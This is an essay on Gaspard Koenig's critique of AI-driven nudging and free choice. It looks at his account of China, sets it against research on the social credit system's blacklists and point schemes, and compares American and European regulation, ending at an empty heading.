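# Gaspard Koenig on China's social credit system and rival models of AI governance

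## Koenig's journey and their argument about free choice

Gaspard Koenig, born in 1982, is a French liberal philosopher, essayist and novelist. *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual", 2019, new edition 2024) compares how China, the United States and Europe live with artificial intelligence (AI). In Koenig's view, China is the counterexample, a country where AI serves social order at the individual's expense. Koenig's account of China includes the social credit system, a mix of blacklists, reward lists, company records and local point schemes through which China tries to make people and firms keep rules and promises. Koenig's verdict on all three powers rests on the broader claim that AI weakens people's habit of choosing for themselves, a habit liberal societies depend on.

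Koenig came to the subject from politics as much as from philosophy. According to a short biography from The Portobello Bookshop, they passed the *agrégation*, France's competitive examination for teachers, in 2004, wrote speeches for Christine Lagarde, then economy minister, and worked in London for the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. In 2013 Koenig founded GenerationLibre, a liberal think tank whose presidency has since passed to the philosopher Monique Canto-Sperber. They launched Simple, a movement against bureaucracy, in 2021 and then sought to run in the 2022 presidential election. In *Déclaration de candidature*, Koenig promised to reduce French law to one volume, pay every adult a universal income and create a property right over personal data, and warned that digital manipulation threatens free will. The bid failed because Koenig did not get the 500 sponsors among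 elected officials that a candidate needs. In *Nature et liberté en 2050*, a talk from November 2024, Koenig (2026) described promoting classical liberal thought for some ten years before ecology took over as the major subject.

### Around the world with one question

For the 2019 book, Koenig travelled west around the globe, from Oxford and Cambridge to the American east coast, California, Shanghai and Beijing, then home to Paris by way of Tel Aviv and Copenhagen. *Das Ende des Individuums*, the 2021 German translation, gives the number of specialists Koenig spoke to as 125, including researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, lawmakers and artists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known theorist of AI risk, declined Koenig's request in one line. Koenig often arrived in a city with a half-empty schedule and filled it through introductions, and they admit that luck shaped the result. The book therefore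 records what willing insiders told a curious outsider, and is far from a survey of the field. The reviewer for Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, found Koenig's title of philosopher slightly irritating and placed the book in the French tradition of the essay.

Koenig took the question from the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of the bestseller *Homo Deus*. Harari holds that science already treats free will as a fiction and that AI will put this theory into practice in daily life. He expects useful devices to make the individual's will redundant, and he doubts that democracy, free markets and human rights can survive them. Koenig started from that conclusion and debated it with Harari in Tel Aviv near the end of the trip. The question matters to liberals because individual rights, markets, the vote and criminal justice all presuppose someone who makes choices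 and is responsible for them.

### From prediction to steering

Machine learning, the technique behind most current AI, finds patterns in large amounts of data and uses them to make predictions. With enough data about one person, a company can estimate what that person will click on, watch or buy, and how those choices would change if the same options appeared in a different order or at a different time of day. The company can then use the presentation most likely to get the choice it wants. This is a nudge, a way of presenting choices that steers people without forbidding any option.

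Koenig traces how psychology, economics and neuroscience weakened the idea of free will until people seemed like creatures whom others can and should steer, von Ungern-Sternberg explains in *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, a review from IRDT, an institute for law and digitalisation at the University of Trier. AI then let businesses do this cheaply and everywhere. In *Digital Feudalism*, an excerpt from the book that appeared in English in 2023, Koenig counts advertisements, notifications, recommendations and messages among everyday nudges. Using a browser that shows trackers, Koenig found more than a hundred programs sending out their browsing history, clicks and searches.

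In this account, people give up their freedom gradually. Enjalbert (2019), who reviewed the book for *Philosophie Magazine*, singles out Koenig's image of a "turnstile" society. People hand over the choice of a route, then of a film, a job candidate or a partner, and comfort and efficiency make each step feel too small to resist.

The damage to institutions follows from how liberals usually define a free act, as one that nobody forced. A nudged choice meets that definition because every option stays open, so a person might go a whole day without being coerced and still decide very little for themselves. Koenig suggests that an uncoerced act may still not be free. If so, the customer is no longer always right, because an algorithm helped to produce the customer's wants. The voter's preference and the defendant's guilt become doubtful for the same reason. Koenig applies the argument to these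 institutions in chapters whose titles range from an economy without a market to a legal system without culprits.

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that fits Koenig's turnstile story about comfort and effort. People learned about a topic with either Google search or an AI system, then had to advise a friend unaided. Those who had used AI gave shorter, less individual and less helpful advice. They had also spent less time learning, learned less, and felt less strongly that the knowledge was their own. But the experiment concerns learning, and the Google group also relied on an algorithm to rank their results. Koenig's further claim that lazier thinking leads to hollow elections and courts is still an inference.

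Koenig considers the loss of judgement a greater danger than the two that make headlines, a hostile superintelligence and mass unemployment. On superintelligence, the interviews persuaded Koenig that AI is a kind of illusion. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, said that such systems reproduce the results of thought without reproducing the process. A small child recognises cats after meeting a few, whereas the image classifiers of 2019 needed vast numbers of pictures that people had already labelled. Such labelling is itself work, and Siddharth Suri, a Microsoft researcher who studies online pieceworkers, told Koenig that as soon as a machine masters one task, new ones turn up for people to do. Koenig also told the sociologist Ivan Napreenko, in the 2023 interview *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia*, that chess is more popular than ever although machines won at it long ago.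 The loss of judgement, in Koenig's view, has already begun. SKEMA Business School's lecture announcement, *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), lists as Koenig's evidence people who blindly follow a recommended film or a map.

Koenig's picture of machines that only correlate has dated badly. It fits the classifiers of 2019 much better than the systems of 2026, and it no longer justifies dismissing superintelligence. The argument about free choice doesn't depend on it, though. More capable systems predict people better, so the fear of losing free choice grows stronger as AI progresses, even though the same progress undermines Koenig's reassurance about superintelligence.

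### The ladder

Koenig holds that steering usually aims at the good of the group. This is the logic of utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should bring about the greatest total (or average) well-being. Koenig explained it to Napreenko with a ladder of ten rungs.

Five people stand on rung 5. A system that maximises the group's average height finds a move that lifts four of them to rung 7 and drops the other to rung 3. The move raises the average from 5 to (4 × 7 + 3) / 5 = 6.2, so the system makes it, even though one person ends up two rungs lower.

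A rule that protects the worst-off would forbid the move, because the lowest position falls from 5 to 3. A rule under which nobody may lose would forbid it too. But a majority vote would approve it by four to one, so the problem existed before computers. The winners could also compensate the fifth person. If each of the four gave up half a rung, the fifth would return to rung 5 and the winners would still be at 6.5.

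Koenig applies the ladder to navigation apps, which do not necessarily show each driver the best route for them, because the routes are meant to improve traffic overall. In a hypothetical case, 100 drivers can take either a side road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a motorway, which takes 10 minutes plus one more for every ten cars on it. If all of them take the motorway, everyone needs 20 minutes. If an app sends half of them down the side road, the motorway takes only 15 minutes and the average falls to 17.5, the lowest possible. The average stays that low only if the drivers on the side road follow the app, even though any one of them could save almost five minutes by switching to the motorway.

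In the interview, Koenig cites no figures from a navigation company on how often drivers lose out in this way, so the conflict is possible in principle but its size is unknown. Drivers might also reasonably accept it. If a different person gets the bad place each day, each of the five on the ladder has a four-in-five chance of rung 7 and a one-in-five chance of rung 3. That again averages 6.2, which is better than a certain 5 for anyone who can tolerate the risk. Koenig's complaint still stands, because it is fundamentally about consent, and the driver never agreed to the goal that the route serves. Koenig looks up distances on Google Maps with geolocation off, studies the route beforehand and tries to memorise it.

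### Free arbitration

Koenig answers Harari by reversing the French term for free will, *libre arbitre*, into *arbitre libre*, or free arbitration. By this they mean the ability to reflect on what shapes one's choices and to set the terms on which one is guided. They do not defend free will in its strongest sense, a choice that nothing causes. Enjalbert traces the idea to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, who thinks an act can be free even if an unbroken chain of causes led to it. For Dennett, freedom depends on whether those causes work through the person's own ability to weigh options and respond to reasons.

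Koenig's older source is Leibniz. In a passage that Jacques Bouveresse (2010) quoted at the Collège de France, Leibniz wrote that something always determines us, from inside or from outside. He held that we are free to the extent that we act and determine ourselves, and subject to the extent that things act on us. Being determined, in this sense, means leaning more towards what will happen than towards what won't. Koenig also takes from Leibniz the idea that the link between causes and effects offers a way out of fatalism, since whoever knows a cause can work on it. In everyday life, for example, Koenig knows what notifications do to concentration, and so has disabled them all and switches the phone off while writing in the morning.

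Nudging blurs Leibniz's distinction between inside and outside. A recommendation works through a person's own tastes and may, over the years, have formed them, so an act can come from within and still follow someone else's design. Koenig responds by placing freedom one step earlier, when a person decides which criteria a system may use. For example, a driver can ask for the scenic road instead of the optimal one, and a reader can list the books on which a shop's software bases its suggestions.

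Alex Elias founded Qloo, a New York start-up whose software recommends music, films, restaurants and dates based on one set of tastes. Koenig reports that Elias added randomness to produce surprises and gave users control over some of the criteria. Elias conceded that this makes the product less efficient and less profitable, because most people would rather blend in.

A weakness of free arbitration is that it takes time, money and skill, as Enjalbert notes. Koenig told Napreenko that technology widens the gap between those who study and those whom algorithms manipulate from childhood. The people best able to set their own terms probably need protection least. Koenig would therefore bar under-16s from social networks and give everyone legal ownership of their personal data to support their personal discipline.

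Robert Hanna (2024), in *The Refutation of Compatibilism and Soft Determinism*, rejects the compatibilism on which Koenig's argument rests. Hanna denies that a person can be both naturally determined and a free agent, as Dennett and other compatibilists hold. If Hanna is right, free arbitration is only a well-organised way of being determined. This would weaken Koenig's politics less than one might expect, because a driver who has set the terms of a route is still in a different position from one who hasn't, and a law can protect that difference without settling the metaphysics. Criminal responsibility, one of the institutions Koenig most wants to save, is harder to defend, because it presupposes a freedom that, on Hanna's view, compatibilism cannot supply.

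### AI or utilitarianism

Von Ungern-Sternberg, the IRDT reviewer, praised the book as the most stimulating on its subject but asked whether Koenig's real disagreement was with utilitarianism rather than AI. The reviewer granted that many AI applications have a utilitarian aim but saw no necessary link between the two, since AI can serve a dictator but also, the reviewer hoped, free people.

Koenig conceded the point in 2023, when they told Napreenko that technology is neutral and human beings simply use it. In support, Koenig cited *The Dawn of Everything*, in which David Graeber and David Wengrow describe how some early communities settled down once they had farming tools while others stayed nomadic. If the tool is neutral, then a person falls to rung 3 because of the rule that somebody gave the system. Free arbitration even depends on this neutrality, since setting one's own terms would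 be pointless if the machine could pursue only one goal.

Utilitarianism is also too narrow a target for Koenig's criticism. He complained to Napreenko about a projector that worked only with Netflix, Google Play and YouTube and required a Google login, after which he received a flood of recommendations. The company was protecting its revenue, not trying to improve the average outcome for a group. Koenig also objects to Harari's imagined algorithm, which would know a person's interests better than they do and serve that person's own good. In both cases someone other than the user sets the goal, which can happen under any moral theory or none.

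Koenig does not consistently treat AI as neutral either. When Napreenko objected that ideology had shaped AI at many turning points in its history, Koenig blamed particular commercial uses. But in the same conversation Koenig agreed with the investor Peter Thiel that AI is communist, and argued that although competition made industry more efficient, it makes AI less efficient because the systems work best on pooled data. *Aux miroirs de l'Intelligence Artificielle* (Alombert, Verdier and Lemoine, 2026) starts from Melvin Kranzberg's dictum that technology is neither good nor bad, but not neutral either, which fits Koenig's evidence better than Koenig's own formula. A technology that works best on pooled data makes central control easier and makes it harder for individuals to set their own terms, without compelling anyone to choose either arrangement. Koenig expects that letting people withhold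 their data will mean less clever cities, more carbon emissions and some accidents that a fully informed system would have prevented, and they accept those consequences.

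## China as Koenig describes it, and what research on social credit shows

Koenig visited Shanghai and Beijing after California and found the mood there hard to resist. In the 2023 conversation with Napreenko, Koenig described the Chinese as confident, relentlessly optimistic and free of taboos. The country reminded Koenig a little of France in the late nineteenth century, full of entrepreneurs who worked hard and expected the future to be better. Koenig had also seen Europeans in China adopt the local view. They criticised Europe's approach to regulation, praised personalised education and thought it very cool to have facial-recognition cameras in schools.

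Koenig's best example is the e-commerce company Alibaba, whose engineers share data with the police. On Koenig's account, they find this perfectly normal because the police catch criminals and there is no reason not to help them. In the West, Koenig added, people value privacy and see the police as the bad guys. Koenig explains the difference by contrasting Socrates with Confucius. Socrates didn't revere the gods of his city and taught people to think for themselves. Confucius served as an official, advised his king on how to govern for harmony and, in Koenig's telling, never opposed authority. Societies in the Confucian tradition see fitting in as a virtue, so a system that lowers one person's standing to raise the group's average seems natural there, and even moral. Koenig concludes that AI fits China perfectly, especially since it also helps the country compete with the United States.

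This argument is more interesting than the usual warning about Big Brother because it doesn't assume a tyrant. If engineers, police and the public all regard sharing data as decent behaviour, nobody has to force anyone to share it, and a European who objects has to explain what is wrong with an arrangement that everyone involved accepts.

Koenig's model for the journey is Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in 1831–32 to see how democracy would work in the future and wrote *Democracy in America*. Koenig told Napreenko that anyone who wants to see what AI will do to a society should now visit China. IRDT's reviewer noted that Koenig also borrows Tocqueville's method, tracing AI through one institution after another as Tocqueville did with democracy. Unlike Tocqueville, who studied America partly to learn from it, Koenig wants China as a counterexample, to give Europeans a well-argued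 answer to how and why not to proceed. One argument for needing that answer soon is that France has already approved smart cameras for the Olympic Games. The reviewer for *Le Quotidien du médecin* thought the claim to be Tocqueville's heir too grand and saw in Koenig a distant resemblance to Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, the founder of *L'Express* and author of *The American Challenge*.

China limits children to an hour of TikTok a day. Koenig, who wants to keep under-16s off social networks altogether, told Napreenko that China understands that such apps deepen inequality.

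When Napreenko asked whether Koenig regretted not interviewing more Chinese people, Koenig answered that it is easy to be charmed by them. A short visit can show how engineers and founders justify their work to a foreign guest. The Alibaba story is fair evidence that some insiders see nothing wrong with helping the police, but a short visit can't show how common that attitude is or what people with reason to fear the police would say. Even long stays have limits. Frédéric Lemaître, a French journalist posted to Beijing, told Lincot (2024) that many Chinese had come to believe that journalists exist only to pass on official information. Someone who believes that may well sincerely give a visiting author the official view.

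Koenig never mentions social credit in that interview, and IRDT, Enjalbert and Le Quotidien du Médecin do not attribute a view of the system to Koenig in their reviews of the book. Research on social credit therefore tests only Koenig's general picture of China, in which technology serves social order with the public's approval.

### Blacklists, points and Sesame Credit

China's leaders built the social credit system to deal with a shortage of trust. Arsène (2021), in *Le système de crédit social en Chine*, points first to unpaid debts and to scandals over unsafe food and medicines, which the courts, lacking independence, had failed to stop. Rocca (2020), in *Crédit social*, adds that the market economy arrived so fast that people suddenly had to do business with strangers. In the 1990s the authorities set up a research group and sent a mission to study, among other things, the American credit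 score, a number lenders use to judge how reliably someone repays. Companies were the main target from the beginning.

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build the system by 2020, promising to reward honest people at every step and leave the dishonest unable to move an inch. Arsène studied the regulations that followed and found no surveillance measures specific to the system, although many foreign commentators had read the plan as an announcement of total surveillance. Arsène describes the result as a kaleidoscope of separate schemes.

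The blacklists give the system most of its force. Each agency draws up lists for its own field and publishes its criteria. The tax administration, for instance, sorts taxpayers into classes from A to D, simplifies procedures for the As, and watches and penalises the Cs and Ds. Agencies then sign agreements with one another about what each will do to the people on a given list. They exchange names and identification numbers but not the underlying files. *China's Social Credit System* (2019), an earlier paper by Arsène for the French think tank Ifri, notes that the lists often reach the national platforms only once a month, and that such simple lists don't need big data or AI.

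The best-known list belongs to the Supreme People's Court, which agreed on 32 types of penalty with 43 other institutions in 2016. A business owner who loses a lawsuit over a debt can be listed for ignoring the court's order to pay, but not just for losing. The court then publishes the owner's name online, where anyone can look it up, and passes it to its partners. The owner can no longer buy a plane ticket, may be unable to take a fast train or stay in an expensive hotel, and faces limits on public employment. In some places, people who phone a blacklisted person first hear a message about the listing. A person gets off the list by complying with the order. According to *China's Social Credit System in 2025*, a guide by the consultancy ChoZan, the restrictions last until the person settles the debt or fine.

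David Kong experienced the first part of this. Chandler (2019), in *How China's Surveillance State Reflects 'Black Mirror'*, recounts that Kong's publishing venture collapsed and left about $240,000 in debts that Kong failed to repay. Kong became one of more than 13 million people officially labeled "discredited". By the end of 2018, the court's list had blocked people from taking some 17 million flights and 5 million fast-train trips. Rocca reports that the official news agency Xinhua counted over 14 million listings between October 2013 and June 2019, but this count includes people who left the list and came back.

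Officials say the list targets *laolai*, people who could pay their debts but refuse to, but it also includes people who can't pay. One of Rocca's Chinese contacts has an aunt whose husband died suddenly and who could not repay a debt. She can no longer buy a business-class ticket on a fast train or book a room in a high-end hotel. When Arsène wrote, China had no adequate personal bankruptcy procedure, so people who couldn't pay had no legal way to clear their debts. Because a listing ends with payment, theirs could last for years.

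City point schemes get more attention abroad and usually matter less. Rongcheng, a city of about 680,000 people, gives each resident 1,000 points and a grade between AAA and D. Residents lose points for fines and unpaid bills and gain them for charity, helping relatives or heroism. A good grade brings cheaper gas or electricity, better loan terms and bicycle hire without a deposit. Rocca reports that 90 per cent of residents have an A. The city displays photographs of its best citizens, much as officials did in the socialist era. Neighbourhood committees and local notables spot the good deeds.

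Changsha, the capital of Hunan province, is stricter. Under its 2019 rules, everyone starts with 800 points. Residents gain points for giving blood, winning a prize or giving the police tips, and lose them for traffic offences, unpaid wages and breaches of Communist Party discipline. Those with more than 900 points receive perks. Those with fewer than 700 may face higher interest rates and, if they work for the city, lose the chance of promotion. Anyone on the Supreme Court's blacklist drops to zero immediately. These rules are an exception to the Ifri paper's statement that personal ratings carry only perks, although the national planning commission has said that a low score must not cut anyone off from essential public services.

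Sesame Credit is a commercial score that Alibaba's affiliate Ant runs for its own customers. Ant keeps the formula secret but names five kinds of data: credit history, behaviour and preferences, financial means, personal profile and social connections. Arsène says social connections count for 5 per cent of the score, and Rocca says spending history and payment behaviour together count for 60 per cent. A high score can let users rent a bicycle without a deposit, help them with a visa application or impress people on a dating site. A low score carries no official penalty, although Sesame Credit takes some public blacklists into account. The central bank at first encouraged such private scores as a basis for lending, then gave the national licence to a new company, Baihang.

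Of all these schemes, Sesame Credit comes closest to what worries Koenig. Arsène estimates that the state's lists hit a small group of people very hard, whereas commercial scores influence the small daily actions of far more people, some 500 million by one count. Users trade tips on how to raise their scores and adjust their behaviour to suit the platform. This is a nudge in Koenig's sense, but it comes from a company's loyalty scheme, and the appeal of discounts can be explained without Confucianism.

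### The system in 2026

On 31 March 2025, the central leadership of the Communist Party and the State Council issued new guidelines with 23 measures. The aim, according to the government website gov.cn, is a system with unified rules that covers all types of entities and supports a single national market. According to the state magazine Beijing Review, those covered include government departments, companies, social organisations, individuals and the courts, and there are plans to use blockchain, a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter, to help manage credit records.

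The guidelines still don't create a universal score for every person and company, as Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) points out, and they focus on trustworthy business dealings. A company that officials class as seriously dishonest can lose access to government funds and tax incentives and be barred from issuing securities, Interesse writes in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*. The leadership also wants more blacklists in property, energy, internet services and recruitment. Experts quoted on gov.cn expected the guidelines to address fragmented rules and data silos, which implies that both problems remained after eleven years of building the system.

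Getting off a list is now a regulated procedure. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China*, a law firm's briefing, describes rules on "credit repair" that took effect on 1 April 2026 and govern how a company applies to have negative records removed. The Social Credit System Development Law, meant to give the whole system a firmer legal basis, has still not been passed. NPC Observer, a website that follows China's legislature, listed it as not yet enacted in January 2026. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), a May article that covered only some of the planned bills, did not mention it. Until such a law passes, people and companies depend on many separate guidelines, agreements and local rules.

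### How much control?

Nobody in China has a single lifelong score, and government agencies would struggle to produce one. Rocca describes institutions that guard their data because information gives them power, and data collected so crudely that officials can't combine them. Some trials failed, including a 2010 pilot in Suining that sorted residents into classes from A to D and was later withdrawn. Arsène attributes the failure to residents' refusal to accept such grades, while Rocca blames absurd criteria and false information. Suzhou cut short the trial of a voluntary app in 2020. Rocca also points out that the authorities have older ways of finding dissidents.

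A low-tech system can still do harm. The Ifri paper warns that blacklists restrict people's movement, borrowing and work, sometimes out of proportion to the offence, and that local officials may use them to enforce norms that aren't in any law. Changsha, for example, takes points from residents who "abuse" the right to petition the authorities about an injustice, and officials presumably decide what counts as abuse. Even two journalists at Xinhua, Wang Juebin and Pan Ye, complained in 2020 that the schemes had become a catch-all and left too much to local discretion. It is unclear whether the schemes make people more honest. The official figures count additions to and removals from the lists, but Arsène notes that they don't show that being listed caused anyone to pay.

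Software plays a much larger part in police surveillance than in social credit. In Xinjiang, the western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, a police program combines records on everything from banking to family planning and flags people who might become a threat. According to *Who needs democracy when you have data?*, nobody outside knows the exact algorithm, but reasons for a flag may include visiting a particular mosque, owning many books, buying a lot of petrol or receiving calls from abroad. The police visit the people it flags and may send them to prison or a re-education camp without formal charges. A person flagged in Xinjiang may have broken no rule, whereas a debtor on the court's list disobeyed a judge and can usually find out how to get off it.

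Elsewhere, the police have used similar tools for more ordinary purposes. Tournier (2020), in *Intelligence artificielle Sommes-nous encore libres ?*, reported that early in the Covid-19 pandemic the authorities used facial recognition to trace people who had been in Wuhan and were breaking confinement rules, and that police then went to their homes.

The data that Alibaba's engineers share go to the police, which makes their ease about sharing it more troubling than anything in Rongcheng's points scheme. This link to the police also exposes a gap in Koenig's theory, which is about people who lose their freedom while every option stays open. Someone whom the police take to a camp has lost their freedom by force, and any liberal can say what is wrong with that without a theory of nudges.

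AI may not fit China perfectly. A 2023 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber argued that machine learning's self-reinforcing errors are likely to be worse under authoritarian rule. If a program sends more police to one district, for instance, they will record more offences there, and the new records will seem to prove the program right. In a democracy, journalists, courts and opposition parties have some chance of exposing the mistake. The post presents this argument as plausible, not established, but it cites work by Eddie Yang, a doctoral student in San Diego who had independently reached a similar conclusion.

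China's leaders also worry about AI. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, holds that they can't separate the race for AI from the need to preserve the Party's control. In Noovo Info's *Le chef du renseignement chinois alerte sur les dangers de l'IA* (2026), the country's intelligence chief warns that "hostile forces" use generative AI to invent political rumours. AI therefore helps people produce text the police object to, even as it helps the police watch them.

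### Approval, and which Confucius

Koenig's claim about culture has some support in opinion research. Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed Chinese people online about social credit. More than two thirds viewed it positively, according to a July 2018 university press release cited in an essay in the art journal e-flux. But Arsène reports that Kostka also found that few people knew of the government's schemes, perhaps because many confused them with private credit ratings. Some respondents may therefore have approved of private benefits, such as hiring a bicycle without a deposit, rather than government penalties, such as travel bans.

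Censorship makes such polls harder to interpret. Respondents can't be sure who will see their answers, so some may hide their objections. Others answer honestly but have mostly seen official praise of the system. Rocca wrote to just under forty Chinese acquaintances, mainly students, professors and lawyers, to ask whether they knew their own score or those of friends and family, and none did. Many found the Western headlines baffling or even insulting, and several thought that fair and transparent schemes could make society safer and more civil. Rocca stresses that this was not a scientific survey. But worries about abuse came up only when conversations grew longer and deeper, which rarely happens in an online questionnaire, so the polls may miss these worries.

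The reasons these people gave were mostly practical. Anyone who has lost money to a swindler or worried about unsafe food might welcome a list of cheats, whether they live in Lyon or Changsha. Rocca objects to treating China as the West's opposite, since Western societies are also replacing open repression with gentler forms of control that most people accept. France's smart cameras fit this argument at least as well as they fit Koenig's. Rocca's point weakens Koenig's use of China as a counterexample, but it supports Koenig's deeper fear that people can give up freedom willingly.

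Chinese people don't all prize fitting in, either. *La Chine à bas bruit* (Béja, 2025) reviews an anthology of independent-minded writing that has continued to appear under Xi Jinping. The review opens with the closure of Youxing, an independent bookshop in Chengdu. When someone asked online why it was closing when its events were so fascinating, the owner replied that this was the reason. If outsiders hear few dissenting voices in China, censorship is at least part of the reason.

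Confucius also provides weak support for the contrast. The sinologist Cheng reports in *Histoire intellectuelle de la Chine* that scholars now dispute the unity, coherence and continuity of the *Analects*, the collection of sayings through which most readers know Confucius. In *Confucius revisité*, Cheng treats the "return of Confucius" in mainland China as a striking present-day phenomenon. What Koenig takes for an ancient inheritance may therefore owe a good deal to a recent revival.

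Some modern Confucians draw different conclusions from the tradition. An essay from the Berggruen Institute tries to separate Confucianism from "big data-backed Qin-style governance". The Qin dynasty unified China in 221 BC and became known for its harsh laws. *Confucianism in and for the Modern World* warns that "surveillance capitalism and surveillance socialism" both threaten individual freedom, a worry Koenig shares.

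The *Analects* gives these readers some support. When a disciple asks how to serve a ruler, Confucius tells him not to deceive the ruler but to oppose him openly, which is hard to reconcile with Koenig's claim that Confucius never opposed authority. Elsewhere, Confucius warns that people governed by laws and punishments will try to avoid the penalty without feeling shame, whereas people led by virtue and ritual will correct themselves. By that standard, barring debtors from planes is the inferior method, and Rongcheng's photographs of model citizens are closer to what Confucius favored.

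## American commerce and European regulation in Koenig's comparison

The book compares China with two rivals, Europe and the United States. In the IRDT reviewer's summary, China embraces technology regardless of the harm to freedom, in the tradition of Confucius. Europe loves freedom but is hostile to technology to the point of self-destruction, which Koenig links to the Stoics, the ancient philosophers of self-command. The United States takes a middle path, in the tradition of Protestantism. The headings in the German edition are blunter: the triumph of Confucius, Stoic suicide and the convulsions of Protestant morality.

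Some Stoics thought a person might choose death once a decent life had become impossible, and Cato killed himself rather than live under Caesar. If Europe behaved like Cato, it would keep its principles but lose the means to defend them. The Stoic label is hard to square with Koenig's own advice, though, because he recommended a "2.0 Stoicism" to Napreenko, citing Montaigne, who knew his own greed for news and disciplined it. Stoicism is therefore sensible when a person switches off a phone but suicidal when a continent gives up technology. Koenig needs to distinguish using technology on one's own terms from doing without it, and the label blurs that difference.

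Koenig's travel notes describe mixed feelings about technology in America. A San Francisco museum asked visitors to describe technology with three words from a list of about thirty. Visitors chose "creativity" and "progress", but not "surveillance" or "alienation". City Lights, a bookshop in the same city, had filled its first shelf with attacks on the industry. Koenig concluded that most Americans don't share the progressive elite's reservations, although museum visitors are weak evidence for that.

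### Silicon Valley's liberals

Koenig accuses American technology firms of undermining the liberalism they profess. In Enjalbert's summary, liberalism's leading defenders are also sabotaging the foundations of liberal societies, too fond of innovation to measure the risk to the individual. Koenig borrows the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's word "dividual" to describe the resulting user, who is broken down into a separate set of digital coordinates for each system that tracks them.

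Koenig doesn't think the internet had to develop this way. Citing Jaron Lanier, who coined the term "virtual reality", Koenig told Napreenko that tech circles in the 1990s dreamt of an open, libertarian internet, before advertising, targeting and personalisation took over.

The book's introduction raises the question of what separates Google from the Chinese Communist Party if both use the same nudges for the same utilitarian ends. One answer is that Google has no police force, and users who dislike its suggestions can go elsewhere. But American companies have also helped the state watch people. In *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) recalls Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosure that the US government ran extensive surveillance, often with the help of tech companies. The American public learned of this from a leak, whereas Alibaba's engineers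 openly told a visitor about their work with the police. That difference fits Koenig's claim that the two cultures feel differently about the police, but the American case also shows that a culture's suspicion doesn't prevent companies from sharing data with the state.

Secrecy bothers Koenig almost as much as steering. Koenig had to get through a complicated series of approvals to reach people at Google, and argues that the public has a democratic right to know what goes on inside the company that supplies its search results. Siddharth Suri, the Microsoft researcher, had studied Amazon's online pieceworkers for years without ever speaking to the people in charge of them at Amazon. An investor who hosted Koenig at a restaurant where Silicon Valley's investors make their deals said that the place is deliberately hidden from satellite navigation. The investor also thought that neither founders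 nor investors had any idea of the social and political effects of their products.

Napreenko noticed that the book repeatedly describes founders who forbid their own children to use what they develop. Koenig called this pure hypocrisy and gave Steve Jobs and the iPad as an example. Such parents make their children read and exercise, Koenig said, while working-class children have smartphones from the age of two. These are anecdotes, and a parent who limits screen time may be worrying about sleep or homework. Still, they suggest that some of the people who build these products doubt that freedom of choice is enough to keep a child safe.

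### A door without a lock

Koenig complains that Europe fears technology too much and that its rules protect people too little, though these two complaints seem to conflict.

The first complaint, Enjalbert reports, is that democracies cede power to autocrats if they renounce the risks of progress. *Vive l'arbitre libre*, a review in Le Quotidien du Médecin, already described Europe as a political and technological dwarf. But a country can forbid particular uses of AI and still build it. Koenig supports some bans, including France's ban on mobile phones in middle schools and one on social networks for under-16s, and also approves of an Austrian proposal to protect cash in the constitution. By 2023 Koenig found Europe's prospects "encouraging".

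König's second complaint is about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since 2018. It required companies to be more transparent, but König writes that in practice people click "I agree" even more often and still can't challenge or negotiate the terms. Companies now ask for permission, but they ask after they already have access, and people have no effective way to keep them out.

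This is a little unfair. Many of the banners go back to an older EU law on cookies, and the GDPR lets people withdraw consent, see what a company holds about them and often have it deleted. But the GDPR doesn't let them answer a company's terms with their own. Someone willing to share their location with a map service for one journey, provided it keeps no record, can only accept, refuse or look for a setting the company offers. Koenig's two complaints are therefore compatible, since a law can burden companies without giving their users any bargaining power. Koenig wants people to own their personal data so that they can bargain over its use.

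### Competition and pooled data

Napreenko objected that legal limits on AI would make Europe less competitive. Koenig answered that such limits would reduce efficiency, not competition. In his view, competition makes AI less efficient by splitting up the data, which is why China builds colossal monopolies and pools information in a "data lake".

Pooling data matters most where examples are scarce, as with rare diseases or unusual searches. Suppose a company wants to know what share of people prefer one of two designs, and the true share is half. If it asks *n* people at random, the typical error is 0.5/√*n*. A monopolist with 10,000 users would be off by about 0.5 percentage points, and ten rivals with 1,000 each would be off by about 1.6. With a million users in total, the errors shrink to 0.05 and 0.16 points. Dividing the data by ten always roughly triples the error, but in the larger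 market the difference is only about a tenth of a point, which few customers would notice.

Internet search is a good example of Koenig's claim. The US government's antitrust case against Google had just gone to trial when Napreenko's interview appeared in October 2023. Koenig predicted that Google would become less efficient if it lost, and that people would have to decide whether they valued efficiency or freedom more. He chose freedom, which he says includes competition.

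In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He noted that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and that this volume helped it improve its results. In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but barred it from exclusive distribution deals and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. Both sides appealed.

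The order to share data weakens Koenig's dilemma. Two companies can use the same data without using it up, so a court can try to increase both competition and pooling. Users may lose some privacy, because more companies then hold traces of their searches. Koenig ought to worry instead about the conflict between pooling and people's control over their data, which arises with or without a monopoly.

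The claim fits today's AI developers less well. Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, accepts the usual view that China has an advantage in data, which comes from a huge consumer market and close online surveillance and helps with facial recognition. But censorship restricts what Chinese language models can learn from, which gives American companies the advantage in generative AI. America's biggest lead is in hardware, where its companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against 10 per cent for Chinese companies. Chinese developers lead in open models, which anyone can download and build on, and these now underlie more applications worldwide than American models do. Several companies compete at the frontier, and their models have improved very quickly. Much of their training data is public text that every developer can copy,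 so an extra competitor doesn't leave the others with less data.

China's record doesn't fully match Koenig's comparison either. The government has used antitrust law to restrain Alibaba and Tencent, as Bradford's earlier essay notes, and Chinese agencies guard their data from one another. Koenig's fear of concentration still has a basis, but the concentration increasingly results from the price of chips and data centres. Bradford thinks the gains from AI will most likely go to a few dominant companies and a few countries.

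### Bradford's three models

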